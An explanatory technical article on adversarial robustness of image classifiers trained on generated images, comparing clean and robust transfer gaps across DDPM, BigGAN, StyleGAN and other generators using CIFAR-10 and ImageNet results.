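# Why adversarial robustness transfers less readily than clean accuracy from generated to real images

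## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and training on generated images

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from thousands or millions of labelled examples. These examples used to be photographs, but since about 2021, researchers who want classifiers to withstand deliberate tampering have also trained them on pictures made by another neural network. Classifiers trained this way often label ordinary photographs accurately, but their resistance to tampering carries over less well to those photographs.

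Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

### Two ways to count a correct answer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and an attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image at once, yet a person would barely notice.

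Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat correctly, but labels it "dog" after an attacker darkens some pixels by a few levels and lightens others, the photograph counts towards clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. One successful perturbation is enough to rule it out, even if a million others would leave the label unchanged. A photograph that the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation counts towards neither, so robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy.

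For the two-class case, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote this as a sum:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where its prediction changes, as the cat does. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary an image falls, while robust accuracy also depends on how far the image is from it.

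A model can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues re-tested one earlier defence, it had 95.34% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at roughly the usual perturbation budget.

### Adversarial training

The standard remedy is to attack the network while it is still learning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed this as one optimisation problem inside another:

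$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x is a training image, y its label, δ the perturbation and θ the network's adjustable weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The bars with the ∞ sign mean the largest change δ makes to any single pixel value, which must stay within ε. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation.

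Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds an approximate answer:

1. Start from the training image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each colour value, whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss.
3. Move every value one fixed step in the direction that increases the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, so all values move by the same amount.
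4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Suppose a pixel's red value is 100, so it can range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103. If more red keeps increasing the loss, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The trainer then updates the weights on the perturbed image and computes a new attack for the next batch, because the network has changed. Zhang and colleagues estimated that adversarial training takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

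Adversarial training makes networks partly robust. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with it in 2017 had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

Much later work replaces the plain loss with one called TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

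The first term rewards the network for labelling the unaltered image correctly. The second penalises any difference between its output on that image and its output on the perturbed copy x′. The weight β (written as 1/λ in the original paper) sets how much the second term counts. In that paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, as β increased from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The second term does not use the true label, which is useful when labels are unreliable, as they can be for generated images.

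### What AutoAttack adds

Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require checking every allowed perturbation, which is infeasible, so researchers attack each test image and count how many are still classified correctly. An image may still be classified correctly because the classifier is robust on that image or because the attack was poor, so the measured figure is always an upper bound. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out that unsuitable attack settings can make a model look more robust than it is.

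PGD on its own is prone to overestimating robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and the usual loss function, cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it brings the network's confidence in the correct label so close to 100% that the computed gradient rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to move in.

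AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that automatically reduce their step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the classifier thousands of times. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier ones.

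Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, but it only estimates robust accuracy, so Croce and colleagues list a lower figure when someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model.

### Why robust training runs out of images

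Long training rarely harms ordinary networks, but it badly harms adversarially trained ones. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the error under attack on test images. This error fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. None of the usual remedies for overfitting, used on its own, did clearly better than stopping training early.

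Clean accuracy falls much less than robust accuracy late in adversarial training. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports a run without generated images in which robust accuracy fell by 9.1 points from its peak to the end of training, while clean accuracy fell by 2.0 points.

The most likely cause is a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a toy problem with two classes, each a round cloud of points in d dimensions, set up so that one labelled example is enough to classify new points with about 1% error. For a fixed perturbation size, robust classification needs a number of examples that grows roughly as the square root of d, whatever the learning method. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the square root is about 55, but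 this is only a rough guide because the theorem leaves constants open and photographs are not round clouds. The extra data needed for robustness also depends on the distribution. In a second toy problem, where every coordinate takes one of two values, a simple non-linear classifier avoided the need for it. Still, under attack, their CIFAR-10 network classified almost all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images.

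The obvious way to improve robust accuracy is to train on more photographs. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports that one leading network reached 65.87% robust accuracy with extra images and 57.14% without them. The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its owners later withdrew because it contained offensive material. For many problems, no such collection exists, but a generative model can produce as many images as time allows.

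### Where the generated images and their labels come from

Most of the generated images come from two families of model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns random noise into an image in a single pass, and the other learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Sampling is fast, but the first network can succeed by producing a narrow range of convincing images, and this lack of variety makes them less useful as training data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps. Sampling is slower, but the images tend to be more varied.

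Gowal and colleagues checked this by pooling equal numbers of training, test and generated images and finding each generated image's nearest neighbour. With a perfect generator, that neighbour would be another generated image a third of the time. The figure was 70% for BigGAN and 42% for DDPM, an early diffusion model. It was 45% for StyleGAN2, which is also a GAN, so the particular model seems to matter at least as much as the family.

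Generated images are of limited use for training a classifier unless they have labels. Wang and colleagues use class-conditional sampling, in which the researcher requests images of a class, such as "ship", and uses that class as their label. If the generator can't produce images by class, a separate classifier has to label them afterwards. For their DDPM images, Gowal and colleagues used a non-robust classifier with 95.68% accuracy on real test images. Both methods produce some wrong labels, but training seems to tolerate a fair number. When Gowal and colleagues used a labeller with only 74.47% accuracy, the final classifier still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% for the same network trained without generated images.

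### The usual procedure

1. Train a generative model on the real training set, and on nothing else. For CIFAR-10 that means the 50,000 training photographs.
2. Sample a large number of images, usually a million or more.
3. Label them, and often filter them too. For their one-million-image set, Wang and colleagues sampled five million, scored each with an ordinary classifier and kept the top fifth of every class.
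4. Train a new classifier adversarially, usually on a mixture. A typical recipe draws 30% of each batch from the real images and 70% from the generated ones.
5. Test it on real photographs that neither the generator nor the classifier has seen, once unaltered and once under AutoAttack.

The share of real images in step 4 can also be zero. This setting isolates transfer best, because the classifier then learns about real images only through the generator.

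The procedure works very well against robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues saw a nine-point fall without generated images, and no such fall with a million of them. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call the procedure arguably the most effective remedy so far and build their own method on it.

### Distribution shift and the transfer gap

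Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the training and test data. Generated images introduce a shift because no generator perfectly reproduces the distribution of the photographs it was trained on. The images may be slightly too smooth or leave out unusual poses. Filtering them shifts the distribution further, and their labels may follow a slightly different rule from the one people used to label the photographs.

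The transfer gap puts a number on what the shift costs a given classifier:

$$\text{transfer gap} = \text{accuracy on held-out generated images} - \text{accuracy on real test images}$$

The formula gives a clean gap when applied to clean accuracy and a robust gap when applied to robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier scores 94% on unaltered generated images and 91% on unaltered photographs, so its clean gap is 3 points. If it scores 72% and 62% under attack, its robust gap is 10 points. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, the robust gap ranged from under 6 points to over 50, depending on the generator.

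The generated images in the formula have to be held out from the classifier's training. Otherwise the gap would reflect both memorising the training images and moving from generated images to real ones.

The transfer gap is also different from the ordinary drop from clean to robust accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. The best CIFAR-10 model of Wang and colleagues has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, both measured on real photographs. The 22.6-point difference is the accuracy the classifier loses when real images are attacked, and it could be the same whether the transfer gap was large or small.

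## How large the difference is

Testing the claim that robustness transfers less readily than clean accuracy means comparing two transfer gaps. This requires four figures from one classifier: its clean and robust accuracy on held-out generated images and on real test images. Most papers report one or two of these. The evidence still favours the claim, but it comes from different experiments, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the generator.

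### The four-figure test

Write C for clean accuracy and R for robust accuracy. The claim is that the robust gap is larger than the clean gap:

$$(R_{\text{gen}} - R_{\text{real}}) - (C_{\text{gen}} - C_{\text{real}}) > 0$$

Rearranging the terms gives:

$$(C_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{real}}) - (C_{\text{gen}} - R_{\text{gen}}) > 0$$

The left bracket is the accuracy that an attack removes on photographs, and the right bracket is the accuracy it removes on generated images. So the robust gap exceeds the clean gap exactly when attacks reduce accuracy more on photographs than on generated images.

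The invented classifier from the previous section scores 94% on unaltered generated images and 91% on unaltered photographs, a clean gap of 3 points. Under attack, it scores 72% and 62%, a robust gap of 10 points. The attack lowers its accuracy by 22 points on generated images and 29 points on photographs, and the 7-point difference between these drops equals the difference between the two gaps.

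Measuring the difference requires both clean and robust accuracy, each on generated and real images. A gap of 10 points in robust accuracy might only mean that the generated images are easier to recognise, attacked or not. The gap in clean accuracy could then also be 10 points, and robustness would have transferred as well as clean accuracy did. Results on photographs alone are also ambiguous, because a network that has never seen a generated image can lose just as much accuracy under attack. Wang and colleagues list one such network that loses 28 points.

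The clean and robust accuracy figures also have to come from the same classifier. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so an ordinary network's clean accuracy can't substitute for a robust network's missing figure.

### Generated and real test images on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues measured robust accuracy on generated and real images. They adversarially trained copies of a WRN-28-10, a common image network with 36 million weights, on generated images alone. Each copy's training set contained between 1,000 and 1 million images from either DDPM or BigGAN. They then attacked each copy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs and on 10,000 held-out images from the same generator as its training set. The attack combined AutoAttack with another strong method, MultiTargeted, and had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

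With DDPM images, robust accuracy was 58.43% on photographs and the robust gap was 5.74 points, so it must have been about 64% on generated images. With BigGAN images, robust accuracy was 43.34% on photographs and the gap was 51.61 points, which implies about 95% on generated images.

No network comes near 95% robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images at this perturbation budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using much more compute and 300 million generated training images. A WRN-28-10 trained on the real CIFAR-10 images has 54.44% robust accuracy on photographs. The BigGAN-trained network scored 40.5 points higher than that on generated images and 11.1 points lower on photographs. Most of the BigGAN gap therefore seems to come from how easy the BigGAN images are.

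Gowal and colleagues suggest that BigGAN images are easy because they vary so little, and their filtering of those images may have made them easier still. They describe the network as overfitting to BigGAN samples. The test images were held out, so memorising the training images can't fully explain this. The network became robust on the kind of image BigGAN generates, and much of that robustness did not transfer to photographs.

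The paper plots clean accuracy on photographs without printing values for these two networks, and it doesn't report clean accuracy on generated images. A rough bound on the clean gap is still possible for BigGAN. The plot's axis begins at around 60%. If the BigGAN-trained network scored at least that on photographs, its clean gap was at most 40 points, even if it labelled every generated image correctly. Its robust gap would then be at least 11 points larger than its clean gap. The same method doesn't work for DDPM, because clean accuracy on the generated images could be anywhere between 64% and 100%.

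The nearest substitute for the missing DDPM figures comes from CIFAR-5m, a public set of 6 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, released with *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020). Its creators sampled the images from a DDPM trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate, and set aside 5 million for training and the rest for testing. To see how closely the set resembled CIFAR-10, they trained two kinds of network with standard training on 50,000 images from one set or the other, then tested each network on both.

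Clean accuracy was almost the same on generated images and photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-5m scored 89.4% on generated images and 89.0% on photographs. A WRN-28-10, which is a larger network, scored slightly higher on photographs (91.2%) than on generated images (90.3%).

These gaps probably make transfer look better than it is, because CIFAR-5m is a hard test for any network. Networks trained on real photographs also got 9% to 10% of the CIFAR-5m test images wrong, though they missed only 3% to 5% of the real ones. The labels are a likely reason. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) labelled DDPM images with three very accurate classifiers, which disagreed on up to 10% of the images. Some images were hard even for a person to label. A classifier can't score much above 90% on a test set if a tenth of the labels are close to arbitrary.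 The same problem would also lower robust accuracy on DDPM images, though, so it distorts both gaps in the same direction.

Together, these experiments give a WRN-28-10 a clean gap of about −1 point and a robust gap of about 6 points on DDPM images. This fits the claim, but the two gaps come from different networks. One had ordinary training on 50,000 images, and the other had adversarial training on a million images labeled by a different classifier. The 7-point difference is therefore only a reasonable guess for diffusion images of that generation.

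Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on between 2,000 and 10 million StyleGAN images, then measured clean and robust accuracy on 100,000 held-out StyleGAN images and on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. They published the results as curves without printed values. To limit the computation needed to train on millions of images, they used a PGD attack with only four steps, in both training and testing. They warn that robustness against such a weak attack may not hold against AutoAttack. They report that clean and robust accuracy both kept rising with more training images, on both StyleGAN images and photographs.

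| Network and training images | Clean, generated | Clean, real | Robust, generated | Robust, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training, 50,000 DDPM images (*The Deep Bootstrap Framework*) | 89.4% | 89.0% | not reported | not reported |
| WRN-28-10, ordinary training, 50,000 DDPM images (*The Deep Bootstrap Framework*) | 90.3% | 91.2% | not reported | not reported |
| WRN-28-10, adversarial training, 1 million DDPM images (Gowal and colleagues) | not reported | curve only | 64.17% | 58.43% |
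| WRN-28-10, adversarial training, up to 1 million BigGAN images (Gowal and colleagues) | not reported | curve only | 94.95% | 43.34% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training, up to 10 million StyleGAN images (Sehwag and colleagues) | curve only | curve only | curve only (weak attack) | curve only (weak attack) |

Later work has added little to the table, because it usually aims for higher scores on photographs. To study how robustness grows with scale, Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained many networks on generated images alone, with up to 100 million images per network and seven levels of image quality. These networks are almost ideal for measuring the transfer gap, but Bartoldson and colleagues report accuracy only on the real CIFAR-10 test set, so the gap can't be calculated from their results.

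### A second meaning of transfer

Transfer can also mean how well a classifier trained on generated images performs compared with one trained on photographs, when both are tested on the same real photographs. This comparison needs no generated test images, which may be why it is much more common. It can also lead to the opposite conclusion about whether robustness transfers less readily than clean accuracy.

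The 54.44% for real training images is an average over ten networks that Gowal and colleagues trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with a spread of 0.39 points. The network trained on DDPM images alone reached 58.43%, which made it 4 points more robust on photographs than the networks trained on photographs. Sehwag and colleagues got a similar result with a ResNet-18, which reached 53.1% under AutoAttack after training on a million DDPM images and 48.7% after training on the real ones.

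The DDPM-trained network is 5.7 points less robust on photographs than on generated images, but 4 points more robust on photographs than a network trained on photographs. A paper that reports only the second comparison can easily give the impression that no robustness was lost in going from generated images to photographs.

The number of images is the likely explanation. The generated set was twenty times as large as the real one, and Gowal and colleagues think that DDPM supplied many more good and varied images than the original set contains. A million generated images can be more useful than 50,000 photographs even though each one may be less useful, especially in adversarial training, which is already short of data. But a larger number of images is not always enough, since BigGAN's images left the network 11 points less robust than the real ones did.

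Clean accuracy, by contrast, is clearly lower when a model is trained on generated images than on the same number of real ones. In the CIFAR-5m experiment, a ResNet-18 scored 89.0% on real images after training on generated ones and 95.0% after training on real ones. A WRN-28-10 scored 91.2% and 96.8%. More generated images make up most of the loss but don't seem to raise accuracy above what real images give. When Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way on a million DDPM images, it reached 94.8%, roughly level with the 95.0% for real images.

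For good diffusion images, the second meaning makes robustness look like the easier property to transfer. A ResNet-18 trained on a million DDPM images had about the same clean accuracy as one trained on 50,000 photographs, and its robust accuracy was 4.4 points higher. The baseline explains much of this. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 95% clean accuracy, which leaves little to gain, while adversarial training on the same photographs gets the ResNet-18 to only about 50% robust accuracy.

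Weaker generators also usually reduce robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues also trained networks on a million images from E2GAN, a GAN. Under ordinary training, these images gave 92.7% clean accuracy on photographs, only 2.1 points less than DDPM images. Under adversarial training, they gave 39.6% robust accuracy, 13.5 points less. Across all seven generators in the study, clean accuracy varied by about 10 points and robust accuracy by about 21. The clean and robust scores for each generator come from different networks, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially, so they don't amount to the four-figure test either.

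Experiments that mix generated and real training images avoid that problem, since each network is tested for both clean and robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10, a slightly deeper relative of the WRN-28-10, on real images alone and then on mixtures of real and generated images. Adding StyleGAN images raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 86.0% but lowered robust accuracy from 53.1% to 52.5%. Adding DDPM images raised clean accuracy to 87.0% and robust accuracy to 60.6%. The 0.6-point fall with StyleGAN is small enough to be noise, but the 8-point gap in robust accuracy between the two generators is not. The gap in clean accuracy is only 1 point.

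Gowal and colleagues found a similar result with StyleGAN2. At the best mixing proportions, its images improved clean accuracy by up to 3.45 points, compared with 2.05 for DDPM images. But DDPM images improved robust accuracy more, by 6.29 points compared with 3.73 for StyleGAN2. Gowal and colleagues tuned the proportion separately for each generator, which may explain why GAN images improved robustness on CIFAR-10 in their experiments but not in those of Sehwag and colleagues. Sehwag and colleagues did find that GAN images improved robustness by 2 to 3 points on two collections of face photographs, one of people and one of animals.

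Results on other datasets are less consistent. The table below compares networks adversarially trained on real images alone with networks adversarially trained on both real and generated images. The ImageNet row is from Gowal and colleagues, with a budget of 4/255. The other rows use figures that Wang and colleagues collected or measured, with a budget of 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

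| Dataset | Clean accuracy, without → with | Gain | Robust accuracy, without → with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.29% → 93.25% | 8.0 | 57.14% → 70.69% | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.86% → 75.22% | 14.4 | 30.03% → 42.67% | 12.6 |
| SVHN | 92.87% → 95.56% | 2.7 | 56.83% → 64.01% | 7.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 51.56% → 53.62% | 2.1 | 21.56% → 23.40% | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | 68.74% → 68.78% | 0.0 | 44.44% → 45.30% | 0.9 |

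Robust accuracy gained more than clean accuracy on three of the five datasets and less on the other two. The networks trained with generated images often also had longer training or larger batches, so not all of each gain is due to the images. Still, the table rules out a general rule that generated images help clean accuracy and do little for robustness. Newer work by Huang and colleagues supports this. They report that generated images remain useful on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and that they complement a further training signal taken from the diffusion model's internal features.

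The rest of the argument is therefore about the first meaning, the drop from generated to real test images.

### Classifiers without adversarial training

Most people who train on generated images don't use adversarial training. They care mainly about clean accuracy, which they usually test on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their generator is often Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text descriptions and was trained on a huge collection of web images. This setup differs greatly from the CIFAR-10 experiments, where the generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

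Without adaptation, generated images are poor substitutes for ImageNet. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, generated 1.3 million images from 80 text templates such as "a photo of a dog". Classifiers trained on these images alone got about 30% of real ImageNet photographs right. Classifiers trained on real images lost up to 20 points of accuracy when tested on the generated ones.

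Adapting the generator substantially improves accuracy. In *Real-Fake*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to match real ImageNet images more closely. They added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the average features of real and generated images, and they guided the generator with captions of real images and the average image features of each class. A ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, reached 70.9% accuracy on real photographs after training on as many generated images as ImageNet has real ones, and 76.0% with ten times as many.

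A well-trained ResNet-50 reaches about 80% accuracy when trained on the real images, so by 2023 the loss in clean accuracy had shrunk from around 50 points to about 4. The training recipes differ between these studies, which could easily affect the last few points. The adapted generator had also been trained on the real ImageNet images, so this result is not evidence that generic web-trained generators can replace a dataset.

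Those figures were all measured without an attack. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, attacked existing models trained on generated images and compared them with models trained on photographs. They used a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, because networks without adversarial training have little resistance to anything larger. They ran a 20-step PGD attack and a one-step attack, both on real ImageNet images.

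Besides ordinary classifiers, the comparison covered CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, and SynCLIP, a version trained on generated images. MoCo v3 and SynCLR learn image features without labels, so the researchers trained a final classification layer for each on real ImageNet images. ViT-B is a transformer, unlike the ResNet. The last column gives adversarial accuracy as a share of clean accuracy, which Singh and colleagues call relative robustness.

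| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.12% | 16.71% | 20.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.89% | 1.27% | 2.96% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.78% | 20.45% | 26.64% |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 50.96% | 5.06% | 9.92% |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.27% | 6.31% | 9.24% |
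| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 55.11% | 2.02% | 3.67% |
| MoCo v3 | 1.2 million real | 76.66% | 9.11% | 11.88% |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.46% | 6.18% | 7.68% |

In every pair, the model trained on generated images is more fragile. The difference is most extreme for ResNet-50, where training on generated instead of real images left about half the clean accuracy and less than a tenth of the accuracy under attack. Singh and colleagues conclude that models trained on generated images are significantly more vulnerable, especially supervised ones, while SynCLR is roughly comparable to competing models.

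How large the difference looks depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The ResNet-50 lost 37 points of clean accuracy and 15 points under attack, and the ViT-B and CLIP pairs also lost more points of clean accuracy. A score of 16.71% can't fall by 37 points, so the ratio is probably more informative. But the four-figure test uses points, and anyone using only points would conclude from the same table that clean accuracy falls more.

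SynCLR has higher clean accuracy than MoCo v3, so weak clean performance can't explain why it does worse under attack. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the models come from different research groups with different training recipes, and recipes matter a great deal. MAE, which was also trained without labels but only on real images, kept 1.98% of its clean accuracy under PGD, less than any model in the table. DINOv2, also trained on real images, kept 22.14%. The supervised results are harder to dismiss, since all five models trained on real images kept at least 20%, and the two trained on generated images kept 3% and 10%.

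These results are evidence that training on generated images can produce a more fragile network, but they do not measure a robust transfer gap. An ordinary network has no trained robustness to carry over to photographs, and the researchers did not attack it on held-out generated images, where it might have been just as fragile. The CIFAR-10 measurements of 5.74 and 51.61 points remain the clearest published figures for the transfer gap.

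## The view that generated images lie too far from real ones

In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, the robust gap was about nine times as large for BigGAN images as for DDPM images. An obvious guess is that BigGAN's images lie further from real photographs, and that a classifier loses more robustness as this distance grows. Sehwag and colleagues made this guess precise by proving that the distance between generated and real images limits how much robustness can change. They also built a measure of closeness that ranks generators very well. These results support the claim that distance matters, but they are weaker evidence that distance explains why robustness falls more than clean accuracy.

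### How distance limits the loss of robustness

Robust accuracy counts the images that withstand a fixed budget. Sehwag and colleagues work with average robustness instead, which is the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{h(x')\neq y} d(x, x')\Big]$$

Here h is the classifier, D is a distribution of labelled images, and d is a distance, such as the largest change to any colour value. If fooling the classifier takes a change of 4/255 on one photograph and 12/255 on another, its average robustness on the two is 8/255. An image the classifier already misclassifies counts as zero.

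Write D for the photographs, D̃ for everything the generator can produce, and S for the generated images in the training set. Robustness on photographs is then a sum of three terms:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D) = \mathrm{Rob}(h,S) + \big[\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,S)\big] + \big[\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)\big]$$

The first term is robustness on the training images. The second is the change in robustness from the training images to new images from the same generator. This change is usually a loss, and it shrinks with more training images. The third is the change from generated images to photographs, which is the robust transfer gap with its sign reversed, measured in distance instead of accuracy.

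This split explains how training on a million DDPM images can give a ResNet-18 higher robust accuracy than training on 50,000 photographs (53.1% against 48.7%). The generated images reduce the generalisation loss by more than the loss their shift adds.

To limit the third term, Sehwag and colleagues use the conditional Wasserstein distance. Take all the photographs of cats and all the generated cats, and pair them off so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. Do the same for every other class, then average over the classes:

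$$\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\min_{J}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)\sim J}\,d(x,\tilde x)\Big]$$

J stands for a way of pairing the images of class y. If each class is equally common in both distributions, then for any classifier:

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)\big| \le \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The proof is short:

1. Take a photograph of a cat and its generated partner.
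2. Find the nearest input to the partner that the classifier does not label "cat".
3. That input is also an error for the photograph, because both images are cats. This is why the pairing has to stay within classes.
4. The photograph's distance to this error is at most its distance to the partner plus the partner's distance to the error.
5. Average over all pairs. Robustness on photographs can exceed robustness on generated images by at most the average distance within pairs. Swapping the two roles gives the other direction, which limits the loss on moving to photographs.

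The limit doesn't depend on network size or training method, so it holds for every classifier. It can't be tightened for every case, because Sehwag and colleagues show how to construct, for any classifier, a second distribution that reaches the limit exactly, by moving each image part of the way towards its nearest error. They leave open whether some training method always does better than the limit. They also show that mixing in real images shrinks the limit only in proportion, to (1 − p) times the original when a share p of the mixture is real.

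They tested the inequality on ten artificial classes, each a cloud of points in 128 dimensions, for which a related and slightly larger distance has an exact formula. The inequality held. They did not compute the distance for photographs, because it is very hard to estimate from samples. The true distance on CIFAR-10 could therefore exceed the classifier's entire average robustness, in which case the theorem would allow that robustness to fall to zero.

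### ARC and the seven generators

As a substitute, Sehwag and colleagues proposed a measure called ARC. They train a second network, a discriminator, to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker perturbs both kinds to confuse it. Without an attack, the discriminator may be almost always right. As the budget ε grows, the attacker can make photographs look generated and generated images look real, until the discriminator is right only half the time, as if by tossing a coin. ARC is the area between its accuracy curve and the 50% line:

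$$\mathrm{ARC}=\int_0^\infty\Big(\mathrm{Racc}_\varepsilon-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

Racc is the discriminator's accuracy under attack. When the two kinds of image are close, accuracy falls quickly and the area is small.

Suppose a photograph and its generated partner are at most 2ε apart. An attacker with budget ε can move both to the point halfway between them, where no discriminator can tell which was which. Only pairs more than 2ε apart can lift the discriminator above chance:

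$$\mathrm{Racc}_\varepsilon-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac12\Pr\big[d(x,\tilde x)>2\varepsilon\big]$$

Adding this up over all budgets gives 4 × ARC ≤ cwd.

A small ARC doesn't prove that robustness will transfer. The first theorem shows that the loss of robustness is at most the conditional Wasserstein distance, and this inequality shows that four times ARC is also at most that distance. Two quantities with the same upper bound need not be related. ARC also ignores class labels. A generator that made perfect images but swapped "cat" and "dog" would have an ARC of zero, and a classifier trained on its images would misclassify nearly every cat and dog. The case for ARC therefore depends on how well it predicts results.

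It predicts them well. Sehwag and colleagues sampled a million CIFAR-10-style images from each of seven generators and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each set, with no real images. They then measured robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs. The table also gives the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, and FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), the most common score for generators. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of a network trained on ImageNet, and lower scores are better.

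| Generator | Source of labels | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | separate classifier | 53.1% | 94.8% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | generator | 45.0% | 91.2% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | separate classifier | 43.5% | 92.3% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | separate classifier | 39.6% | 92.7% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | generator | 33.7% | 87.4% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
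| NDA | generator | 33.4% | 84.9% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | generator | 32.4% | 86.7% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

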